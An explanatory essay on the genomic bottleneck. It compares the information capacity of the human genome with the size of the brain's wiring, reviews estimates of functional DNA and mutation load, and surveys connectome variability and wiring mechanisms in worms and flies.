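# The genomic bottleneck and the description length of the brain's learning algorithm

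## What is the argument from the size of the genome?

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. A list of every connection in the human brain would need several hundred thousand times as much. Neuroscientists have puzzled over this gap for decades, and since 2019 some have called it the genomic bottleneck. Some neuroscientists and some AI forecasters argue that the genome has no room to describe a finished brain, so the inherited design must be short and consist mostly of rules for learning. If they are right, a computer program that learns as well as a person does might also be short.

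### Bits, genes and synapses

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, such as the two sides of a tossed coin. Choosing among four such options takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. In general, choosing among n such options takes log₂ n bits, the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n. Eight bits make a byte.

DNA is shaped like a long ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two small molecules that fit together. Adenine always pairs with thymine, and cytosine with guanine. Either molecule can be on either side, so each rung has four possible forms and carries two bits. A gene, as traditionally defined, is a stretch of DNA that holds the information for one protein. *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution* puts the number of such genes in humans at under 20,000, roughly as many as in a worm one millimetre long.

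The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. One neuron passes signals to another at a contact point called a synapse. The complete map of these connections is called the connectome.

The last term, description length, is the number of bits in the shortest specification of a thing, given an agreed machine that reads the specification. The formal version for computer programs is Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the lyrics of "Ninety-Nine Bottles of Beer" run to more than ten thousand characters, but anyone can write them all out from one verse and an instruction to repeat it with one bottle fewer each time, which together take about two hundred characters. The shortest way to specify ten thousand characters of random typing, however, is to copy them out.

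Wiring can be compressible in the same way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives two examples in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). The first is a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which specifies a grid of any size, though not an interesting one. The second is an instruction to find the network that best plays the board game Go, given the game's rules. This instruction fits in one sentence, but the network it specifies is large and intricate. Finding this network takes an enormous amount of computation, but the description length includes only the instruction.

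### The calculation

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that comes to

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

A person carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information. Zador rounds the figure up to a gigabyte and compares it to about an hour of streaming video. This is an upper bound because it counts every base pair, including any that have no function or don't affect the brain.

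On the other side of the comparison, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. A list of connections has to name, for each synapse, the neuron at the far end. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 36.5 bits, which Zador rounds to 37. In other words, 37 yes-or-no questions are enough to find any neuron in the brain. The whole list then needs

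10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

Dividing the second total by the first gives a ratio of about 600,000.

Zador writes that the genome is "at least six orders of magnitude too small". Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so this slightly overstates the ratio of 600,000 that his own figures give. His inputs are deliberately low, though. He writes of "more than" a thousand synapses per neuron, and he leaves out the few extra bits needed for each connection's strength. Other authors count more synapses. The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux (2012), in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, gives around 10¹⁵ connections, as does *The Human Connectome*, a proposal to map the brain's wiring. With ten times as many synapses, the ratio exceeds six million.

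Zador's group later gave a lower range. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the gap between wiring and genome at "5 to 6 orders of magnitude". They count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with 10¹⁰ neurons and at least 10¹⁵ bits of wiring, and they round the genome down to 10⁹ bits. These rounded figures give six orders of magnitude, while using 6 × 10⁹ bits for the genome gives a little over five.

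Alexei Koulakov, a co-author of that paper, had earlier presented the calculation as a formula, in which wiring N neurons with s synapses each takes N × s × log₂ N bits. In his slides, *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, he uses 10¹⁰ neurons and 10⁴ synapses per neuron and gets about 400 terabytes, or 45 years of high-definition video. He describes the growth from a one-gigabyte genome as roughly 10⁵-fold, although the ratio is 400,000. Much of the disagreement is therefore rounding, because a ratio of around half a million is given as "six orders" in one place and "10⁵" in another.

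The choice of what to count matters far more. In notes from January 1965, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg assumed that a neuron can reach only its neighbourhood (Lederberg (1965)). He let each neuron choose 100 partners from 10,000 neighbours, at 13.3 bits per choice, for a total of 1,330 bits. He then subtracted 525 bits, because the order in which one lists the partners makes no difference to the wiring. That left 805 bits per neuron and about 8 × 10¹² bits for the brain. (The same correction for order would take roughly a quarter off Zador's total, which changes little.)

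*Lost in translation* assumes one bit per synapse, which it calls implausibly low, and arrives at 10¹⁴ bits. At the other extreme, *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) assigns one bit to every pair of neurons that could conceivably connect. That gives 10²² bits for 10¹¹ neurons, though nearly all of these pairs are unconnected in a real brain.

| Source | What it counts | Bits for the wiring | Ratio to a genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits |
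|---|---|---|---|
| Lederberg | 100 partners per neuron, chosen from 10,000 neighbours | 8 × 10¹² | 1,300 |
| *Lost in translation* | one bit per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 17,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | existing connections in the cortex | at least 10¹⁵ | at least 170,000 |
| Koulakov | existing connections in the cortex | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 530,000 |
| Zador | existing connections in the whole brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 620,000 |
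| *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* | every possible pair of neurons | 10²² | 1.7 trillion |

The ratios span nine orders of magnitude, but even the smallest puts a full list of connections out of the genome's reach.

This calculation compares the most information a genome could hold with the length of one particular description of a brain, a plain list of its connections. A list is the shortest description only if the wiring follows no pattern, like the random typing. The calculation therefore shows that the genome cannot store the list, but it does not show how short a description of real wiring could be. The connections that the genome does not list may follow from compact rules, as the grid does. They may also arise by chance as the brain grows, or come from experience. Most of the disagreement over the genomic bottleneck is about how much of the wiring to attribute to each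 source.

### Who noticed the mismatch

Shuvaev and colleagues call the mismatch "long recognized", and people had noticed it before it had a name. Lederberg was interested in memory and did not compare his total with the genome. Carl Sagan made that comparison in his popular book *The Dragons of Eden* (1977). He wrote that the first organism with "more information in its brains than in its genes" appeared somewhere in the Carboniferous jungles.

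Changeux measured the genome in genes rather than bits. In 1973 he, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin published a theory in which the growing brain makes more synapses than it needs and electrical activity determines which ones survive. In 2012 Changeux wrote that one purpose of the theory was to explain how the brain became so much more complex during evolution while the number of genes stayed nearly constant. He had already compared the two in his 1978–79 lectures at the Collège de France. Mammals were then estimated to have between 20,000 and 100,000 genes, and Changeux (1979), in *Communications cellulaires*, observed that the complexity of the nervous system seemed considerable compared with that of the genome.

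He also offered a partial answer, taken from the biologists Lewis Wolpert and Julian Lewis. If a series of yes-or-no signals determines an embryonic cell's fate, twenty signals can distinguish 2²⁰ fates, about a million. A few genetic switches in combination can therefore produce a great variety of cells. His book *Neuronal Man*, first published in French in 1983, has a section called "The Simplicity of the Genome and the Complexity of the Brain".

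Genome sequencing later made the contrast starker. According to *Climbing Brain Levels of Organisation from Genes to Consciousness* (Changeux, 2017), a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human has 85 billion, yet both species have some 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in 2000 that about 30,000 genes were too few to account for the brain's complexity, and that genes therefore could not matter very much to the mind. Simpatico, in a review of *The Birth of the Mind*, describes this "gene shortage" view as one of the two main targets of the book, which the psychologist Gary Marcus published in 2004. Marcus had already sketched his reply in a short essay, *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002). He borrowed Richard Dawkins's comparison of DNA to a recipe, since DNA contains instructions for assembling an embryo but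 no picture of the finished product. His example was pax-6, a gene whose protein switches on other genes, which switch on others in turn, until some 2,500 genes are building an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered this cascade artificially on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. Marcus concluded that a small number of genes is compatible with a mind that has a great deal of structure at birth.

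Zador introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" in 2019, along with the calculation in bits that later authors repeat. He used it for the compression that occurs because whatever evolution has discovered about wiring a brain must fit into the genome to reach the next generation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term for the mismatch, as Shuvaev and colleagues do. The two uses are related because the mismatch forces the compression.

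### The argument in steps

The full argument starts with the size of the genome and ends with a conclusion about the size of an AI program. It combines claims made by different people, and some people accept the early claims but not the later ones.

1. The genome is small. It holds at most about 750 megabytes.
2. Only part of it concerns the brain. The same DNA also has to provide for the liver, the skeleton, the immune system and the ordinary running of every cell.
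3. So the inherited design of the brain is short: some fraction of 750 megabytes, and perhaps a small one.
4. So the design must be mostly rules for learning. It cannot list the connections, and it has little room for knowledge about the world, so most of what an adult brain contains must come from experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) takes a position close to this one, on which the genome specifies a process of development and that process builds a brain able to learn.
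5. Humans differ from chimpanzees by less still. Whatever gives humans their greater general intelligence must lie somewhere in the genetic differences, which amount to a few megabytes.
6. So the step to human intelligence is small, once the machinery that other animals share is in place. Zador reaches a similar view by another route. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and he sees no evidence that their brains use any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks.
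7. So AI may need only a short program. If a few megabytes of rules are enough to make a brain that can learn what people learn, a program of similar size might do the same for a computer, given enough computing power and data.

Each step can fail independently of the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Geneticists can estimate how much of the genome affects the brain, but that estimate won't show whether a byte of DNA is comparable to a byte of software, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. Zador accepts the arithmetic but disagrees with the fourth step. He thinks the compressed rules mostly specify wiring, and that they give animals much of their behaviour before any learning.

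## How many bytes of the genome can describe the brain?

The 750 megabytes in the earlier calculation are a ceiling for the whole genome. An estimate for the brain has to leave out repeated sequence, sequence that does nothing, and sequence that matters only to other parts of the body. It also has to allow for base pairs (bases, for short) that carry less than their full two bits. As a formula:

bytes for the brain = bases in the genome × functional fraction × brain's share × bits per base ÷ 8

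Geneticists have reasonable estimates of the functional fraction, which is the share of the genome whose sequence matters to the organism. The brain's share is mostly guesswork, and it affects the answer more than any other term in the formula.

### Repeated sequence

The human genome contains many copies of a few short sequences. One of them, Alu, is about 300 bases long and spreads through the genome using another sequence's copying machinery. The mathematician Warren Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, counts over a million copies, which make up about 11 percent of human DNA.

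The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses Alu as his example in *One Half an Argument*, an essay published by Edge. He starts with a genome of 800 million bytes, eliminates the redundancies and is left with 23 million bytes of useful information, which he notes is less than Microsoft Word. (The biologist PZ Myers later disputed whether such a number describes a brain at all.)

Repeats of this kind can't account for so large a reduction. Dropping every copy of Alu would save only about 80 megabytes. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, estimate that the inactive remains of all self-copying sequences make up between half and two-thirds of the genome. Deleting all of them would still leave at least 250 megabytes. The copies have also mutated separately since they arose, so an exact compression would have to record how each one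 differs. Getting down to 23 megabytes requires discarding sequence because it does nothing, and that takes evidence about function.

### Sequence that matters

The usual evidence is evolutionary. Mutations occur all over the genome, but those that damage functional sequence tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Biologists call this purifying selection. Over millions of years, functional sequence therefore changes less than the rest.

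Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for this pattern in mutations that insert or delete bases. They aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distance from each insertion or deletion to the next. Without selection, these distances follow a predictable distribution. The real genomes had more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this distribution predicts, and the size of the excess shows how much sequence selection protects.

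Humans and mice share only 69 million bases of protected sequence, about 2.2 percent of the human genome. Humans and horses, which have diverged less, share about 111 million. The amount falls with divergence because functional sequence outside the protein-coding genes is gained and lost over time, with half of it turning over in roughly 130 million years. Rands and colleagues extrapolated the trend back to zero divergence to estimate how much of the human genome is functional today. They got 8.2 percent, or 253 million bases, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. At two bits per base, this is 63 megabytes. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional sequence stays constant over time, and they warn that the estimate could be too high.

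The Zoonomia project has since compared 240 species. Using its data, *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) estimates that selection protects at least 332 million bases, or 83 megabytes, which it gives as 10.7 percent of the genome. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives the same number of bases as 11.6 percent because it divides by a smaller total.

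A much lower Zoonomia figure, 3.26 percent, counts only the 101 million bases that Christmas and colleagues could individually identify as constrained while keeping false positives to 5 percent. When they allowed 20 percent, the figure rose to 7.56 percent. For a byte count, the total number of constrained bases matters more than knowing which ones they are. Even the total may miss sequence that became useful recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory elements that selection protects only in primates. In a sample of 141,456 people, the genes that these elements probably control carried fewer disabling mutations than expected.

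The ENCODE project, a large effort to map biochemical activity along human DNA, estimated in 2012 that 80 percent of the genome is functional. National Geographic's *ENCODE: the rough guide to the human genome* explains that this figure included places where proteins attach, stretches that cells copy into RNA, and stretches that affect how DNA folds. This activity is real, but much of it may make no difference to the organism. Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that purifying selection protects less than 10 percent of the genome. If ENCODE were right, at least 70 percent of the genome would keep its function indefinitely with no selection to maintain it. Zoonomia's data support the objection. According to Ponting, the project examined 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins attach, and 88 percent showed no sign of conservation.

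Conservation is the better measure for a description length. A specification of the organism doesn't need to include particular letters if others would work equally well in their place.

For the same reason, even conserved bases usually carry less than two bits each. Three bases could carry six bits, but in a protein-coding gene they only specify one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins, which takes 4.3 bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, expect conserved regions in general to carry less than two bits per base, because a number of alternative sequences could serve the same function.

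They also suggest that the total could be higher than conservation indicates, because selection can favour one base over another too weakly to detect at a single position, and these effects can add up. In one of their simulations, a thousand positions each held less than a tenth of a bit but together held 88 bits. Some of the apparent junk may therefore hold information about traits that depend on very many genes, though how much it holds in humans is unknown.

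### The brain's share

If 60 to 80 megabytes of the genome matter, it is still hard to say how much of that is for the brain, because genes don't divide up neatly by organ. A neuron needs much the same machinery as a liver cell to make proteins and stay alive. Christmas and colleagues found that the most strongly conserved genes tend to process RNA, carry signals between cells in the embryo, or lay out the pattern of the body. The whole embryo, including its growing brain, depends on all of these.

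One mutation can also act in several places. Suppose a mutation usefully makes a type of neuron in the cerebellum more active but also disrupts the auditory cortex. A second mutation in a different gene might then spread because it repairs the auditory cortex. Both now contribute to a working brain, but it would be hard to say which part of the brain either one is "for". If the first mutation had instead disrupted the kidney and the second had repaired it, it would be equally hard to say whether the second belonged to the brain's description.

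The answer therefore depends on what is counted. A count of every functional base that a brain needs would include all the general machinery and might come to most of the total. Counting only sequence that acts exclusively in the brain would give a far smaller number but leave out much of what makes a neuron. For a comparison with software, the most relevant quantity is probably the extra information needed to specify a brain, given cells that can already live, divide and signal to each other. None of the published estimates measures this.

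The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made his estimate in an informal chat message. He took the genome's 750 megabytes, supposed that 90 percent is junk and that a tenth of the remainder is "neural wiring algorithms", and got 7.5 megabytes. He concluded that any innate advantage, such as one in reasoning about cheats, must fit in that space. His 90 percent agrees well with the conservation studies, but the tenth is a round number he introduced with "let's say".

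Smith's final figure is about a hundred times smaller or more, mainly because he was estimating a difference between species rather than a whole brain, which would take far more. He first puts the functional part of the genome at 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes. He then argues that all of this information has to pass through the cell's proteins and their interactions, which he thinks hold only 2.4 million bits, or 32 million if the way cells cut and splice RNA also helps to regulate them. He assigns 2 percent of this to whatever makes humans intelligent and other animals not, which gives 6 or 81 kilobytes. His starting point also looks too low, since the later conservation studies found five to seven times as much functional sequence.

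| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas and colleagues | functional sequence, whole body | at least 10.7% of the genome, two bits per base | 83 MB |
| Rands and colleagues | functional sequence, whole body | 8.2% of the genome, two bits per base | 63 MB |
| Kurzweil | useful information, whole body | redundancies removed from 800 MB | 23 MB |
| Smith | functional sequence, whole body | 98% of the genome is junk | 12.5 MB |
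| Yudkowsky | wiring of the brain | 90% junk, then 10% of the rest | 7.5 MB |
| Smith | what sets human intelligence apart | 2% of the information in the cell's proteins | 6 or 81 KB |

Only Yudkowsky's figure is an estimate for the whole brain. The next table starts from it and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|
| none (10% functional, a tenth of that for the brain, two bits per base) | 7.5 MB |
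| functional fraction of 8.2% | 6.2 MB |
| functional fraction of 10.7% | 8.0 MB |
| functional fraction of 80%, as in ENCODE | 60 MB |
| one bit per base | 3.8 MB |
| brain's share of 2% | 1.5 MB |
| brain's share of 50% | 38 MB |
| brain's share of 100% | 75 MB |

A defensible estimate of how much of the genome describes the brain is anywhere from about 3 to about 83 megabytes. The low estimate uses the functional fraction from Rands and colleagues, counts one bit per base, and assigns a tenth of the total to the brain. The high estimate uses the Zoonomia total, counts two bits per base, and assigns all of it to the brain. The brain's share accounts for a factor of 10 in the 26-fold difference, the bits per base for a factor of 2, and the functional fraction for a factor of 1.3. The true figure could be below the low estimate, because the brain's share could be less than a tenth. Zador's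 list of the brain's connections, at 460 terabytes, is more than five million times as large as even the high estimate.

### Is the genome short of space?

A small byte count could have causes other than a lack of space in the genome. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that a tight bottleneck helped make humans good at novel tasks, because each person has to work out for themselves what their parents already knew. He thinks people would be worse at handling new problems if the genome had passed on more of that knowledge.

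Critics answered that most of the genome is junk. If it had paid to pass on more information, there was plenty of unused space to put it in. Genomes can also grow. Zador points out that the human genome is about average for a mammal, while that of the marbled lungfish is more than 40 times larger. He suggests that the limited capacity of ours may be "a feature rather than a bug", because it favours general wiring rules over specific ones. (A genome 40 times the size of ours would hold 30 gigabytes, which is still about 15,000 times too small for Zador's list of connections.)

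But junk DNA only has to be copied. Functional sequence also needs selection to remove the damage that mutations do to some of it in every generation. The existence of junk shows that the burden of copying is tolerable, but it is no evidence about the burden of removing harmful mutations.

One of Ngo's critics argued that the benefit a gene needs in order to persist is fixed. It must outweigh the rate at which mutations spoil the gene, whether the organism has a hundred useful genes or a hundred thousand. On this view, a genome can hold any amount of information, provided that each base brings enough benefit to meet this condition.

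The opposing view is that all the genes draw on one budget. Suppose that a population is steady and that an average individual has n children, crediting half of each child to each parent. On average one of the n survives to reproduce. Choosing one out of n takes log₂ n bits, so selection can supply at most that much correction per generation. Mutation meanwhile destroys about L × b × μ bits, where L is the number of functional bases, b is the number of bits each one carries and μ is the mutation rate per base. The genome keeps its function only if

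L × b × μ ≤ log₂ n.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use a human mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation. They also cite a historical figure of 1.8 children per adult, which the biologist Dan Graur used in 2017. These numbers imply that the genome can have at most about 35 million functional bases, or 9 megabytes at two bits per base. Rands and colleagues found seven times as many. Humans evidently maintain that many, so the calculation of this limit must be wrong somewhere.

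Mutation load is a closely related puzzle in genetics. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* gives an example with 2.2 new harmful mutations per person. In the traditional model, a fraction e⁻²·², or 11 percent, of offspring survive, so every woman would need to have about 18 children to keep the population stable. *The Case for Junk DNA* uses similar reasoning, with a higher tolerance for slightly harmful mutations, to argue that at most 10 percent of the genome is functional. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky calculated a bound of 25 megabytes for the whole genome, but he later added that simulations had failed to support it. When the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of information that selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple it. If that held generally,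 the entire human genome could be meaningful.

Yudkowsky's bound failed because he assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes a separate death. Sexual reproduction shuffles mutations, so some offspring inherit more harmful mutations than others. Those offspring are the most likely to die, and each of their deaths can remove several mutations.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues found a separate fault in the load argument. It compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations at all, and such a person will never exist. If 5 percent of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent, the chance of being born without any is about e⁻³²⁰. They compared the average with the fittest person likely to turn up among a billion instead. With n now standing for the number of functional sites, u for the rate of harmful mutation at each and s for the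 loss of fitness per mutation, the two comparisons give

- fittest conceivable person: e^(2nu) times the average fitness
- fittest person likely to exist: e^(5√(nus)) times the average fitness.

With 10 percent of the genome functional and s at 1 percent, the first formula gives 24 and the second gives 1.9. A population can't easily have members who leave 24 times the average number of offspring, but it can easily have members who leave 1.9 times the average. With the whole genome functional, the first formula gives about 80 trillion and the second gives 7.4, or 1.9 if each mutation does a tenth as much harm. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think the functional fraction may well be low, as comparisons between species indicate, but they don't think mutation load keeps it low.

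Hledík and colleagues found that the amount of selection needed to maintain a bit depends on how selection acts. It is lowest when selection is weak at each of many positions and sex keeps reshuffling them. When selection is strong, the positions interfere with one another and every bit requires more selection. Information is severely limited without reshuffling. Hledík and colleagues cite a result from Watkins, whose *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* treated breeding as a channel that carries information into the genome. He found that an asexual population of N individuals can maintain no more than roughly ln(N)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate. For sexual species, Hledík and colleagues suspect that genome length or some other factor would limit the information before the selection needed to maintain it did. They add that real genomes, with linked genes and some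 strong selection, will need more selection per bit than the ideal case.

The arguments above concern how much information a genome can keep. The speed at which selection can add information is a separate limit. Nobody has established that maintenance alone caps functional sequence at close to the amount humans have.

Evolution might produce compact designs even if the genome had unlimited room. Imagine a genome of 100 on/off switches. A design that needs 10 of them in particular positions leaves the other 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ settings will work. A design that does the same job with 20 switches leaves 2⁸⁰ working settings, about a thousandth as many. A blind search is more likely to find the first design, and mutations are less likely to break it. This argument is informal, but if it is right, the brain's short description could be a by-product of how evolution searches.

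### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Ngo and his critics were partly arguing about different things, because people use "bottleneck" for three obstacles. One is a lack of storage, which the byte counts measure.

Another obstacle is that genes affect behaviour indirectly, by steering the growth of the brain. This may make it fairly easy for evolution to produce a greater interest in other people, but very hard to produce a method for adding numbers. The seriousness of this obstacle is disputed, since animals do inherit some quite specific abilities, such as a colt's ability to walk within hours of birth.

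The last obstacle is that what a parent learns can't be written back into the genome. When someone learns to make stone tools, the connections in their brain change, but the DNA in their eggs or sperm doesn't change to match, so their children have to learn the skill themselves. Evolution could in principle build part of the skill into the genome over many generations, but only by selecting among random mutations, and by then the technique might have changed.

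Ngo includes all three in what he calls the genomic bottleneck, and he agrees that the burden of a large genome is probably not the main one. He says his claim would be wrong if the inheritance were small because inheriting more wouldn't have been very useful.

More DNA would remove only one of these obstacles, the lack of storage. A child with a genome as large as a lungfish's would still be born knowing no words of its parents' language. So the fact that people have to learn their vocabulary is not evidence that the genome is full.

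## How do small animals build working circuits without learning?

In a small enough animal, the genome has room for a full list of connections. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table showing which neurons connect to which, with a row and a column for each neuron and one bit per square, takes 302² bits, or about 91,000. The worm's genome has 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is over 2,000 times as much. Zador uses the worm as his example of an animal whose genome can encode its wiring as a lookup table.

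The worm's genome has enough room to specify every connection, but evolution may not have used it that way. If the genome did specify every connection, worms with the same genome would have the same wiring.

### How alike two worms are

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues tested this in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), using eight genetically identical worms that ranged from newly hatched to adult. They cut each worm's brain into slices about 30 to 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced every nerve fibre. Three people marked the synapses independently, and a synapse counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

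The layout hardly differed from worm to worm. The researchers could identify every neuron in every animal, and nearly all the fibres that touched at hatching still touched in adulthood. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000, mostly at places where two fibres already met. New connections were more likely to form where the area of contact at birth was larger.

The connections differed much more. About 43 percent of them were missing from at least one worm. These variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults, compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they held only 16 percent of all synapses. Age differences don't explain the result, because about half of the connections varied even when only adults were compared. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least.

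The worm's genome reliably produces the cells, their positions and the strong connections. It does not specify every connection, although it has 2,000 times the space needed to do so. Many of the weak connections depend on something else, which could be chance or small differences in each worm's experience.

### How alike two flies are

The fruit fly's brain has almost too many connections for its genome to list individually. FlyWire, a map of one adult female's brain, has 139,255 neurons and 15.1 million connections between pairs of them. Identifying one neuron out of 139,255 takes about 17 bits, so a plain list of the connections needs roughly 260 million bits. The fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs and can hold 360 million bits at two bits per base pair, so the list would take up about 70 percent of it.

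Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared the two sides of FlyWire with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female fly's brain. They estimated that 99 percent of the hemibrain's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. The number of neurons wholly within the central brain differed by 27, or 0.1 percent, between FlyWire's left and right sides.

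Cell types, meaning groups of neurons with similar shapes and connections, were harder to match. About a third of the types proposed from the hemibrain were not found in FlyWire. Schlegel and colleagues think most of these were defined too narrowly, based on quirks of a single brain. They now count a group as a type only if its members resemble neurons in another brain more than they resemble the other neurons in their own brain.

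Whether a connection between two types recurs depends mainly on its strength.

| Connection between two cell types | How often it recurs |
|---|---|
| any connection in the hemibrain | 53% also in FlyWire |
| any connection on one side of FlyWire | about 60% also on the other side |
| a single synapse in the hemibrain | 16% on both sides of FlyWire |
| more than ten synapses | over 90% on the other two sides compared |

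Connections of more than ten synapses make up 16 percent of all connections but contain about 79 percent of the synapses. The two sides of one fly's brain have the same genome and life history, yet their connections match only slightly more often than those of two different flies (second row of the table). Differences in genes or upbringing therefore can't account for most of the mismatch.

Some of the variation in wiring is measurement error, so real brains are probably more alike than the raw counts suggest. Schlegel and colleagues calculated that 65 percent of the variation in connection strength between the two sides of the FlyWire brain was within the range that mapping errors would produce. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) studied the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Using different synapse-detection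 software on the same fly changed the measured wiring about 80 percent as much as the wiring differed between the two most similar flies.

Newer maps have mostly confirmed the stereotypy. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) mapped a fly's brain and attached nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) mapped the first complete central nervous system of a male fly. The abstract lists 8,069 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in form, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females.

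One exception is a type of neuron in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. It is almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire fly as in the hemibrain fly. Poor food early in life may be partly responsible, since protein starvation in larvae can raise the number. In the FlyWire fly, each of these neurons took input from about six kinds of smell channel instead of nine, which kept the balance of excitation and inhibition about the same. Unlike a fixed list, a rule that divides the available inputs among however many neurons there are could produce this adjustment.

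### Which differences affect behaviour

Variation in wiring can change what an animal does. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, Linneweber and colleagues (2020) watched flies walk towards visual objects and found that some headed for them more directly than others. The difference depended on how lopsided the wiring was in a group of visual neurons, and flies with more lopsided wiring oriented better. Silencing these neurons removed the link between anatomy and behaviour, and artificially making the wiring lopsided improved the flies' orientation.

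The lopsidedness is not heritable. A fly's skill at this task is therefore innate, in that the fly did not learn it, but its genome did not specify it either. Arguments about the genomic bottleneck often treat genes and experience as the only sources of wiring, but this wiring clearly has a third source.

Other features of behaviour do depend on inherited wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies without any training, setting each connection's strength to its number of synapses. For comparison, they scrambled the wiring but kept some of its general structure, such as how many connections each neuron has.

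Many scrambled networks produced rhythms at least as strong as the real ones, so rhythm needs no particular wiring. Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 on a measure that is positive when the muscles alternate and negative when they contract together. The best scrambled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08.

Guan and colleagues then swapped the inputs of individual motor neurons. Swaps among neurons that drive the same muscle group preserved 81 to 96 percent of the score, while swaps between opposing groups pushed it below zero. In these simulations, an input has to reach the right group of motor neurons, but which neuron in the group it reaches matters much less, so a genome has much less information to supply.

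The compass circuit may need more precision. Yad and Nabila trained models with its real wiring until they could hold a direction to within about 1.6 degrees. A 1 percent change in the strength of every connection raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Development is very unlikely to set synapses that exactly. Either the fly's own circuit tolerates such changes better than the models do, or something tunes it after it forms.

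### How development wires neurons without a list

Development starts by giving cells different identities. When a cell divides, its daughter cells can switch on different genes, and each division narrows what their descendants can become. Most of the fly's central brain comes from about 120 stem cells on each side. Each stem cell has its own combination of active genes and produces neurons in a fixed order. A neuron's ancestry and place in that order largely determine its type, so the genome doesn't need a separate gene to specify each neuron.

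The young neuron then grows a fibre, the axon, whose tip is attracted to some chemicals in its surroundings and repelled by others. Many of these chemicals form gradients, with more at one end of a tissue than at the other, which gives the axon a direction to grow in.

The neurobiologist Roger Sperry showed how specific such cues can be. In the 1940s he cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back and the frogs could see again, but they struck downwards at food above them and never learned to correct this. The axons had returned to their old targets even though those connections now misdirected the frogs' strikes. Sperry concluded that axons and targets carry matching chemical labels.

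If every cell had its own label, the genome would again have to list each connection, and matching 1,000 axons to 1,000 targets one by one takes about 8,500 bits. Sperry proposed gradients instead, and biologists later found molecules that fit the proposal. Axons from one side of the eye carry many copies of a receptor called Eph, and those from the other side carry few. The target tissue has a gradient of ephrin, a molecule that repels axons with Eph. Axons with the most Eph stop where there is little ephrin, and the rest spread out in order toward higher ephrin. A second pair of gradients sorts them along the other axis. The same rule works for a thousand axons or a million, so the description does not grow with the number of cells.

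Once two cells touch, molecules on their surfaces affect whether they form a synapse. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* found extensive differences in synaptic wiring between the species but no obvious change in the paths of the nerve fibres. Evolution can apparently change which neighbouring cells connect without rerouting their fibres.

Surface molecules can also label neurons at random. Fly cells can make 38,016 versions of the protein Dscam1 from a single gene by combining alternative forms of several of its parts. Each neuron makes a small, largely random set of these versions. Branches with matching versions repel each other, so the branches of one neuron spread out, while branches of different neurons can overlap. The genome has to encode the protein's parts and the repulsion between matching versions, but not which versions each neuron makes.

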